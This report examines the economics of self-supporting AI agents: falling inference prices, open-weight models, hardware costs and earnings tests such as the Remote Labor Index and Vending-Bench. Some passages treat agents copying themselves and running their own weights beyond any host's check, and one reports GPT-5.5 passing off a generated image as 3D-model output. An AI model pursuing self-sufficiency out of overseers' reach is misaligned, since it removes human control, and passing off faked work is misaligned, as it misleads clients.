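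Contamination, where a benchmark's questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data, makes the model score higher than its general ability warrants. If that model is small and cheap, a series that tracks the lowest price for a given score will show a bigger fall than any user gets. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that tie the ability scale together and found signs consistent with contamination in six. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the annual fall from 0.51 to 0.34 in logs with the pre-registered method, and from 0.75 to 0.35 with another standard way of handling measurement error. The fall is smaller because a step up in ability on the cleaned scale goes with a much smaller step up in price, so improvements in the models on sale contribute less to it.

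Zhu's correction does not carry over directly to Roodman's series, because contamination would enter that series by a different route. But if half of the price fall, measured on a log scale, came from models trained to the test, the rate would drop from thirteenfold a year to about 3.6-fold. Pplware reports that the authors acknowledge this risk and advise against treating their numbers as exact. Epoch AI similarly said its 2025 figures were probably "unusually vulnerable" to contamination.

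All of these series use posted prices. Zhu notes that large customers negotiate discounts that don't appear in the public record. If those discounts grew, actual prices fell faster than the index. Companies may also have set some prices below cost to win customers, and could raise them once investors want a return. That is a risk to an agent's future income, but it doesn't change what the agent pays today.

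Usage data point towards a faster fall. Zhu could weight prices by the number of tokens customers bought for 56 models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many suppliers. In 2025 the quality-adjusted price of that group fell about sevenfold without the weights and more than twentyfold with them. The group includes only models that one marketplace's customers chose in a single year, and prices across the whole panel fell far less over the same months.

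The cost of answering a benchmark question at a fixed level of accuracy seems to have been falling several-fold a year for anyone who keeps switching to the cheapest model that is accurate enough. The fall has probably been more than tenfold a year for newly available abilities and less than fivefold for those more than two years old. Zhu's slower rates apply to tokens rather than questions, so they don't contradict this, but they are a good reason to distrust the upper end of these estimates.

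### New abilities and old ones

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference costs will become a lasting burden on AI, and Epoch AI's reply sets out the disagreement. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Ord argues that it works largely by teaching models to make good use of longer output. A model that thinks for longer costs more every time someone uses it, and the developer can't spread that cost over many customers as it can the cost of training.

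Ord also thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He compared two panels of a chart that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the model's score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, that the slopes are estimated from few points, and that better training algorithms can more than double such a slope.

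Break-even depends on whether a new ability stays expensive. Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are expensive at first, but notes that Ord compared models that were the best available when they came out, so the comparison could not show how cheap the same ability later became. Epoch AI estimates that the cost falls very roughly fivefold to tenfold a year. In its example, a software task that costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it would, at the tenfold rate, cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

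How long an agent must wait to break even depends heavily on how fast inference prices fall. On a job that pays $500, counting only inference costs, the wait would be two years if prices fall tenfold a year, nearly three if they fall fivefold, and nine if they fall 40%, the rate Zhu measures for tokens. Epoch AI also suggests that the fall might slow because, below some size, a model may be too small to have broad skill as an agent, however well its developer trains it. Small models that learn by imitating larger ones do better on benchmarks than elsewhere and tend to be more brittle, so benchmarks would overstate how fast the price of a given ability falls.

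Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a fixed score fell fivefold to tenfold a year, while in the same data the cost of running the leading models rose between threefold and eighteenfold. The cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending per run. Their extreme example is o3 at its highest setting, which cost OpenAI about $3,000 per task on the ARC-AGI puzzle test. In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier likewise described how reasoning models score higher the more one spends on them, while any given score soon gets cheaper.

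The leading models still followed this pattern in 2026. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its charge for storing text in the cache by 75% with Claude Fable 5.1. But the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the new model cost $3.69 per task on its test suite, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, because the new model's answers and reasoning cost more.

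Ord and Epoch AI disagree less than it seems, and which of them is right about a given agent depends on its work. An agent that keeps doing a job models mastered two years ago benefits from the falling prices Epoch AI describes, while one that sells the newest abilities pays the rising frontier prices Ord describes. Competition pushes agents towards newer work, because rivals' costs on old work also fall and the pay for it erodes. An agent that moves to newer work to protect its income will see its inference bill go back up.

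### What an agent pays

For an agent that needs the cheapest model able to do its job, the right measure is the capability-matched cost of a completed task, including failed attempts. Roodman's series comes closest among these because it follows the cheapest sufficient model and counts tokens. Zhu's hedonic index is suited to measuring how prices moved across the market, for example when a statistician deflates an industry's output.

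Most of the savings from falling prices depend on switching models. According to Zhu's matched-model index, an operator who never switches would see its inference bill fall about 7% a year. After a year, the example agent's daily spending on inference would drop from $24 to about $22.40, and the daily revenue it needs to break even would drop from $30 to $28.40. If the operator kept switching to the cheapest model, the agent would need only $7.85 a day at Roodman's rate. To get those savings, someone has to notice that a cheaper model has come out, check that it can do the work, and move the agent over. Pplware reports that Epoch AI acknowledges that real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model. An agent without a sponsor would have to check new models itself, and a benchmark score doesn't reliably show whether a small model can handle a particular job.

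The potential saving is large. *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?*, an August 2026 blog post from Brooks Review, compares token prices with the cost of the output each model needed per task on the Artificial Analysis suite.

| Model | Score | Output price per million tokens | Output tokens per task | Output cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 | $0.28 | 78,000 | $0.02 |
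| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $4.40 | 43,000 | $0.19 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $15.00 | 48,000 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $30.00 | 26,000 | $0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $50.00 | 32,000 | $1.61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | $25.00 | 37,000 | $0.93 |

An agent pays 2 cents per task for output if its job needs a score of 50, and 93 cents, more than forty times as much, if it needs a score of 61. Price per token is a misleading guide to cost per task. GPT-5.6 Sol costs twice as much per token as Kimi K3 but nearly the same per task, because it generates about half as many tokens.

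The figures are rough. For most of the models, the blogger estimated tokens per task by dividing published totals by about 2,700 tasks. The table also leaves out input and cached text. Tom's Hardware's $3.14 per task for Fable 5 is almost twice the table's output-only figure, though the test suite may have changed in the meantime. Leaving out input is a serious omission for agents. In the 100-round job from the first section, the agent processes at least 54 input tokens for every token it writes, while Zhu's main index assumes three. When Zhu raised that to ten, the annual fall across the full set of 500 models went from 0.50 to 0.57 in logs, so a mix closer to an agent's might make the decline a little faster, before any discount for caching.

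There is much less data on long tasks than on exam questions. All five benchmarks behind the thirteenfold figure consist of reasoning questions and puzzles. Most do not require an agent to work through many rounds with outside tools, recover from its own mistakes and deliver something a customer would accept. Of the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues priced, only SWE-bench Verified involves that kind of work. They had 21 price points from 19 models for it, compared with 138 from 93 models for GPQA Diamond. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified is similar to the others but has a much wider margin of error, and they had too few open-weight models to estimate a separate trend for those models.

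Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task directly but could not establish a decline, since all twelve of the resulting intervals include zero. This is partly because Artificial Analysis counted tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Epoch AI's data, so it cannot confirm or refute the thirteenfold fall.

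Retries are another reason price records can differ from an agent's actual costs. These studies usually report the cost of reaching a given score, while an agent is paid per success. A model that looks cheaper in a price series can therefore cost more per finished job if it fails more often on that job. To price long tasks properly, researchers would need to run many models on the same paid work at regular intervals and record input and output tokens, caching and success each time.

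## Small open-weight models and what it costs to run them

The cheapest model that can do a particular job is often open-weight, so an agent's lowest possible inference bill depends on how capable open-weight models are and how much they cost to run.

### How far open models trail the best closed ones

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Both use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The 2026 gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

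For each day in the period, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and the lag grew to six months when they required the open model's actual score to be higher. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 from eight months earlier (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier (153.5). The margins of error are several points wide.

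The true gap is probably larger. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that closed labs sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its estimate of the gap on private benchmarks may be too high, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may not run them well.

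*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyberattack skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and warns against extending either result to other abilities.

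Open models also lag by longer on other tests outside the general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for cyber skills and a September estimate of about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model on cyber tasks at its release but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

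| What the test covers | Cheap option | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | Best open model | 3 months |
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best open model | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cyber tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | Leading open models | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber tasks, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best open model | 6 to 7 months |
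| Four general measures, August 2025 (Epoch AI) | Best open model that fits a home graphics card | 6 to 12 months |

An agent's paid work often resembles the long simulated attack more than an exam, so six or seven months seems a safer planning figure than four, though it is still short. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025.

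The savings from waiting can be very large. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference. These figures cover long agent work, which most of the price series in the previous section leave out. Because the cheaper model never failed these tasks, the figures exclude the retries that a less reliable model would need on others.

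### What fits on a home graphics card

The best open models are too big for a home computer. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026). That is roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H100 data-centre processors.

In August 2025, Epoch AI examined what could run on a single top gaming card, the RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI allowed about 7 gigabytes for the processed form of an 8,000-token history and 2 for other software, leaving 23 for the model. That is enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters, compressed to just over half a byte per parameter. The best models within the limit for each generation of card trailed the frontier by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis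 index, just over 7 months on two question-answering exams, and 12.4 months in a ranking based on users' preferences.

The newest evidence fits that range. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, both small enough for such a card, matched versions of GPT-5. Google released Gemma 4 eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Qwen3.5 27B scored clearly higher than GPT-5's medium setting on agent tasks (55 against 46) but far lower on a test of factual knowledge and of avoiding made-up answers (−42 against −10). That weakness may matter less for an agent that can search the web than for a chatbot, provided the agent looks things up when it needs to.

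A long working history is a bigger obstacle. The 100-round job in the first section ends with a history of 105,000 tokens. On Epoch AI's assumptions, storing that history in processed form would take roughly 90 gigabytes, nearly three times the card's memory. Even a 20,000-token history would cut the largest model that fits from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Newer models store the history more compactly, and an agent can summarise or discard old text, which eases the limit. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag applies to short questions, and an agent on a home card is likely to be further behind on long jobs.

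In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, or about the end of 2027. That would require fitting the same ability into about a nineteenth as many parameters. Even so, the forecast is later than Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months would suggest. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) uses Artificial Analysis scores to find that GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Adding Epoch AI's lag gives a date between September 2026 and March 2027.

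### How a small model matches an older large one

Developers have several ways to get more ability out of a given amount of hardware, and they usually combine them.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers and written reasoning of a larger one. In Epoch AI's data on models that run on a home graphics card, for example, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on the GPQA Diamond science questions in September 2024, and a version that DeepSeek trained on output from its larger model R1 scored 62% in January 2025. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so each token costs the same to produce, but the distilled model writes out its reasoning and uses more tokens per answer.

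Small models can match a stronger model on one benchmark and fall well behind it on another. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, level with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, it scored 52% and Claude scored 77%. An operator who looked only at GPQA Diamond would badly overrate Hunyuan 4B.

A sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model uses only a few of its parts for each token. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters at a time, so producing a token takes roughly as much work as it would in an ordinary 40-billion-parameter model. The whole model must still fit in memory, which makes this design far more useful to a company with many processors than to someone with one card. Epoch AI notes that a sparse model performs better than an ordinary model with the same number of active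 parameters and worse than one with the same total. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with a tenth of the computing that Meta used for the next best open model, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes this to the sparse design, a more compact way of storing the history, and a method of predicting several tokens at once.

Storing a model's parameters at lower numerical precision makes the model smaller. Developers usually publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Rounding them to about 4 bits shrinks a 31-billion-parameter model from 62 gigabytes to 17. The processor also has less to read from memory for each token, so it can run the model faster. Rounding loses some quality, and rounding to fewer bits loses more.

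Developers have also been training small models on far more text. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models had been trained on about 20 times as much as the 2022 Chinchilla analysis recommended. Chinchilla looked for the cheapest way to train a model to a given standard. Training a small model for longer than that costs the developer more once but lowers the cost of running it afterwards, so the developer in effect subsidizes agents that use the model.

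Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* scores the best open model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run at each date. The score rose from 10 to 47 in the two years to May 2026, while the laptop barely improved. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared models that run on local hardware with frontier models on single-turn chat and reasoning questions. The local models won or tied on 23.2% of the questions in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. Over the same period, accuracy per unit of power rose 5.3-fold because both models and chips improved. Neither study covers long jobs, where the AISI results suggest that open models are weaker.

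### What it costs to run a model yourself

Anyone who runs a model on their own or rented hardware can work out the cost of a token from the cost of the machine:

> cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ millions of tokens it produces per hour

Suppose a processor rents for $2 an hour and serves many users at once, producing 1,000 tokens a second in total. That is 3.6 million tokens an hour, at about 56 cents per million. If a single agent rents the same processor to run the same model and generates 50 tokens a second, it gets 0.18 million tokens an hour and pays about $11 per million, twenty times as much.

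To generate each token, a processor has to read the model's active parameters from memory, which takes longer than the calculation. If twenty users are waiting, the processor can read the parameters once and calculate the next token for all twenty. With one user, most of its calculating capacity sits idle.

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) argues that published comparisons of renting and buying are misleading because they assume a full workload. By Little's law, the number of requests in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. If two requests arrive each second and each takes ten seconds, the processor works on twenty at a time. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost on identical H100 processors ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens, depending on how busy they were.

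In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026), an A100, an older Nvidia processor, costs $3.07 an hour to rent from Microsoft's cloud, or about $2,241 a month. At 70% utilisation it produced about 288 million tokens a month, which comes to $7.78 per million. Hosted models cost 15 to 60 cents per million, so the renter would need 13 to 52 times as many tokens from the machine to break even.

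Self-hosting looks better against an expensive closed model. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compared Claude with a model running on four rented processors at $16 an hour. Self-hosting cost 22% more than Claude when the processors were reserved for one developer, but 71% less when other developers shared them. Claude was cheaper per token, at 57 cents per million against $2.83 on the shared processors, because most of its input came from the cache. However, the Claude setup processed 16.9 times as many tokens. That token ratio comes from one case study and could be very different for other work, but it is another reason to compare costs per job rather than per token.

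A home card removes the hourly rent. If it draws 400 watts all day and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses $1.44 of electricity a day. Spreading the card's $2,500 price over three years adds $2.28 a day. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculated that at 1 million tokens a day, savings on hosted inference would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to cover the price of an RTX 5090. The period shrinks in proportion to use, so an agent producing 50 tokens a second around the clock, or 4.32 million a day, would need about five and a half years.

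In the same tests, doubling the text in the model's context roughly halved its speed and doubled the energy per token. On questions that came with long documents, electricity cost 3 cents per million tokens with 8,000 tokens of text and 14 cents with 32,000. These costs are still small, but the slowdown also means the card finishes fewer paid jobs.

### Buying inference or running the weights

The table applies these illustrative prices to an agent that produces 4.32 million tokens a day. It leaves out input tokens, which a host charges for every round. An agent with its own hardware can avoid most of that charge by keeping its history in memory, if the history fits.

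| How the agent gets its tokens | Cost per day | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Buys from a host that serves many customers | $2.40 | The host |
| Rents a whole processor for itself | $48.00 | The company that rents it out |
| Runs a small model on a home card | $1.44, or $3.72 with the card | Whoever has the card |

Shared hosting usually costs less than a dedicated processor. An agent that rents its own processor pays $48 a day for inference that a shared host would sell it for $2.40. That $48 is twice the inference bill of the example agent in the second section. The home card is competitive only when it runs a small model, and somebody has to buy it, plug it in and leave it running, so an agent with only a cryptocurrency wallet would need a person's help.

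Copies of an agent can share a processor, however. Twenty copies that each draw 50 tokens a second would keep the $2-an-hour processor fully busy, and each would pay $2.40 a day instead of the $48 that a single agent would pay alone. A group large enough to fill a processor can therefore run its own weights at about the price a commercial host charges, provided that every copy finds paid work. The ability to copy itself is worth more to an agent than the stake-saving table in the first section suggested, because each new copy also lowers the others' costs.

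Open weights help even an agent that doesn't run the model itself. The supplier of a closed model can reprice, change or retire it, whereas AISI describes open-weight models as a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate. If one host raises its price for GLM-5.2, the agent can buy the same model from another. An agent that breaks even on an open-weight model is therefore safe from a supplier's pricing decisions, but not from a general rise in hardware costs.

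The same feature weakens control over what agents do. The developer can no longer monitor users or close their accounts, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often remove a model's trained refusals. A host can still refuse to serve an agent that does harm. An agent that runs the weights itself avoids that check too, at the higher price in the table, and then only whoever controls the machine can stop it.

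### Memory, power and rent in 2026

Hardware costs for agents rose in 2026. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary computer memory rose by around 90% in the first quarter and kept rising in the second. The three main suppliers had moved most of their production to server memory and to the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors. Memory now makes up 40% to 50% of the component cost of an AI processor. New factories will not add much supply before 2027 or 2028, and the head of one supplier, SK hynix, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. The price of under $2,500 for a home card predates this surge.

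Matsuoka's model of hardware costs adds up the purchase price spread over four years, electricity, and staff and maintenance. On its assumptions, a new Nvidia GB300 costs about $2.76 an hour in 2026, of which only 15 cents is electricity. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reaches a similar figure for a system of eight B300 processors, about $2.85 an hour each over five years. Once its owner has recovered the purchase price, an H100 costs about 32 cents an hour to run. Owners of old processors can therefore undercut anyone who buys new ones, and Matsuoka expects that advantage to last through 2030. Old processors are best suited to smaller models, including most open models that are good enough for routine work once compressed.

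The shortage therefore has a mixed effect on agents that use small models. It makes new capacity more expensive, but it also gives owners a reason to keep old processors in service for longer, which Matsuoka argues holds down the price of routine inference. Limited power gives owners a reason to replace old processors instead. Electricity is a small part of the cost, so a higher tariff matters little, but most data-centre sites can't get a larger supply. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, delivers about 2.2 times as much memory traffic per watt as the H100, so where power is the limit, an owner can eventually earn more by replacing a cheap old processor than by keeping it.

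Rents were well above these costs in the summer of 2026. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* puts on-demand prices for a B200 at $3.70 to $5.90 an hour across the major clouds in June and July. This snapshot does not show whether rents were rising. Large customers may have paid more. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic leases a data centre with more than 200,000 processors from xAI for about $1.25 billion a month, or at most $8.56 per processor-hour.

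Whether rents climb further depends on demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate by Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. They infer that a shortage of computing power is near or has already begun, though they warn that the two rates are hard to compare. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, predicts that prices will rebound periodically and swing widely after 2027, because a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build. Xing also claims that suppliers currently sell below cost. The paper simulates assumed price movements and does not measure suppliers' costs, so it shows how prices could rebound without establishing how likely that is.

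Hardware prices would have to rise a lot to cancel the savings from better models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, excluding changes in hardware prices, better algorithms cut the cost of a fixed level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, the cost would still fall by a third in a year when hardware rents doubled. Matsuoka assumes a much slower gain of about 30% a year, but that figure measures the memory traffic each token needs and leaves out the savings from switching to a smaller model. An agent that kept the same model would pay more per token if rents doubled.

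Matsuoka also gives a 25% probability to a crash caused by a glut of computing capacity. Customers began economising on tokens in the second quarter of 2026, and if demand grows by less than about twofold a year, the companies building data centres now may not recover their money. Agents would benefit from a crash, because owners with idle processors would accept any rent above their running costs. At 32 cents an hour, an agent could rent a whole H100 for $7.75 a day, about a sixth of the $48 in the table but still more than three times what a shared host charges.

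## Controlled tests: can agents earn more than they spend?

Cheap inference helps an agent support itself only if somebody pays for its work. Researchers have tested whether agents can earn money by giving them freelance jobs that people had already been paid to do, simulated businesses to run, and in one case real companies to start. Most scores count what an agent would have earned but leave out what it spent on inference, so a high score doesn't show that the agent would have made a profit.

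### Freelance jobs with known prices

SWE-Lancer, a 2025 test, measured whether AI models could earn $1 million by doing freelance software jobs with dollar prices attached. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to a much wider range of work, because models already did relatively well on the software, research and writing tasks that dominated earlier tests. The index (RLI) is the better guide to whether an agent could support itself by freelancing, since most freelance work isn't software.

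The RLI contains 240 projects, including game development, architectural drawings and audio editing. The researchers bought most of them from freelancers, who supplied the brief, the input files, the finished work, and the time and price of the job. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the total for all 240 was $143,991. An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three trained evaluators compare it with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

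In October 2025 the best of the six agents, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The researchers credited it with the prices the freelancers had charged for those six, a total of $1,720, or about $290 each. The average across all the projects is $600, so Manus succeeded on cheaper jobs than average. The $1,720 in "dollars earned" does not subtract inference costs. According to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, agents could spend up to $30 per project, or $7,200 across all 240. Manus would have broken even only if it spent no more than about $7 per project attempted.

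Anthropic's Fable 5 has since raised the best score to 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that runs the test with Scale Labs. Clark (2026) dated the increase to July 2026 in the newsletter *Import AI 464* and gave a slightly earlier figure of 16.1%. At 15.8%, the price of a finished project has to cover about six attempts instead of forty, so scores from this test become a poor guide within a few months.

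Some of the improvement came from how the researchers ran the test. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. It also raised the spending cap to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The table shows the cost per finished project if the agent had spent its full cap on each of the 240 projects.

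| Agent | Cap per project | Projects completed | Highest possible cost per completed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | $30 | 6 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 15 | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 20 | $600 |
| Fable 5 | $150 | 38 | $947 |

Actual costs were lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the caps so that agents would not reach them on too many projects. But the table shows that an agent can double its success rate without lowering its cost per completed project. At the caps, Fable 5 would have spent $24,000 more than Opus 4.8 to complete 18 more projects, or $1,333 for each extra one.

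Whether Fable 5 would have made a profit depends on which projects it completed. If they averaged $600 each, it would have earned $22,800 and broken even at a cost of $95 per attempt. If they were worth as little on average as the ones Manus completed, it would have broken even at about $45.

Mazeika and colleagues also report "autoflation", a measure that does include the agent's costs. It is the percentage by which the total cost of all 240 projects falls if a buyer uses the cheapest method that works for each one. If the agent fails, the formula uses the freelancer's price and leaves out the cost of the agent's attempt. Suppose an agent spends $30 on each of ten $200 projects and completes one. Autoflation would be 8.5%, because nine freelancers and the one successful attempt cost $1,830, compared with $2,000 for ten freelancers. But a buyer who paid for all ten attempts and then hired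 nine freelancers would spend $2,100, more than hiring freelancers for every project.

### Telling good work from bad

An agent could avoid some of these losses if it had a cheap way to recognise its own bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens each deliverable and decides whether a client would accept it. The researchers adjusted the judge until it approved earlier models' work about as often as people did, then tested it on newer models. It approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people approved 6.25% and 8.33%. Even if the judge approved every acceptable project, more than half of the Opus 4.8 work it approved would have been unacceptable.

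In one project, a client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude model and submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator instead of one made from the model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which current agents do badly. So for now, AI does not make this kind of work cheap to check, despite the hope described in the second section.

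Human checking may still be affordable. In the 2025 tests, evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes per comparison. At an illustrative $30 an hour, that costs $5.70 per comparison, or about $36 per accepted project at Fable 5's success rate. This is a small part of a $600 price, but a real client would need longer because the evaluators had a professional's finished version to compare against.

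### Longer jobs and more expensive ones

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research defined an "affordable time horizon", which adds a cost limit. The model can spend no more than a set fraction of what the person would cost, ranging from 1/4 to 1/32.

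The limit matters because a model can spend more per task either by doing longer tasks or by spending more on the same amount of work. Suppose a person charges $60 an hour, and a model does two-hour tasks for $6, or 5% of the human cost. One new model does eight-hour tasks for $24, which is still 5% of the human cost. Another new model also does eight-hour tasks, but only by generating far more text for the same amount of work, and it costs $240, or half the human cost. Both new models have the same ordinary time horizon, but with a cap of 1/4 of the human cost, or $120, only the cheaper model's eight-hour tasks count.

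Developers can keep making the first kind of improvement without reducing the seller's margin, but they can repeat the second kind only until the model costs as much as the person, unless inference gets cheaper.

Because half the attempts fail, a model at the 1/4 cap spends at most half the human price on each success, and a model at the 1/32 cap spends at most a sixteenth. This makes the affordable time horizon the closest existing measure of how much work an agent could sell for more than it spends. The measure assumes that customers will keep paying the human price, which competition between agents would push down, and it leaves out the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

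The measure also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the RLI and found that the models' success rates instead stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. The models still can't do some work that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but they can finish some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours. The assumption works better for programming. An agent selling a mix of freelance services would do better to choose jobs by type than by length.

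### Running a simulated business

Freelance tests score separate jobs, but an agent that supports itself has to keep making sensible decisions for months. Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses, built a simulation of this called *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Each agent started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and direct a second agent that filled the machine. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula determined how much customers bought at each price. The run stopped after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

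On average over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. A person who spent five hours on the same task finished with $844. Four of the nine models ended with less than the $500 they started with.

Even the best model, Sonnet, increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. In one of the others, it treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, so it couldn't fill the machine. It announced that it was closing the business, and when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and the model running out of working memory. Qu and colleagues suggest a more general cause, that an agent bases each step on what it wrote earlier, so a small early mistake can affect everything that follows. An agent with no sponsor may not survive one bad run, so its average score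 over five runs is a poor guide to how long it would last.

The score does not subtract the cost of inference. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, which would cost $25 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. That is about 1.5% of Sonnet's average gain of $1,718 but about a third of the $72 that Gemini 1.5 Flash gained.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. According to Epoch AI, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The open-weight GLM-5.2 is sixth. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

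The agents may have to pay for some of their inference in this version. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary of the rules, puts usage at 60 to 100 million output tokens per run and mentions that the agent's instructions include a charge of $100 per million. That would come to $6,000 to $10,000 a year, close to what several leading models had left at the end. It is unclear whether the published balances already have this charge deducted. If they do, GPT-6 Astra paid for its output and still made about $15,000. If they don't, its gain would fall to between $5,000 and $9,000, and Grok 4.6, which finished with $9,047, might have made a loss.

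Real prices are lower than $100 per million output tokens. The same output would cost $1,800 to $3,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's list price of $30, and $264 to $440 at GLM-5.2's $4.40. Input tokens would add to both bills. GPT-5.6 Sol gained $9,119 over the year, so it would probably have made a profit in the simulation unless its input bill was several times its output bill.

### Rivals, suppliers and simpler programs

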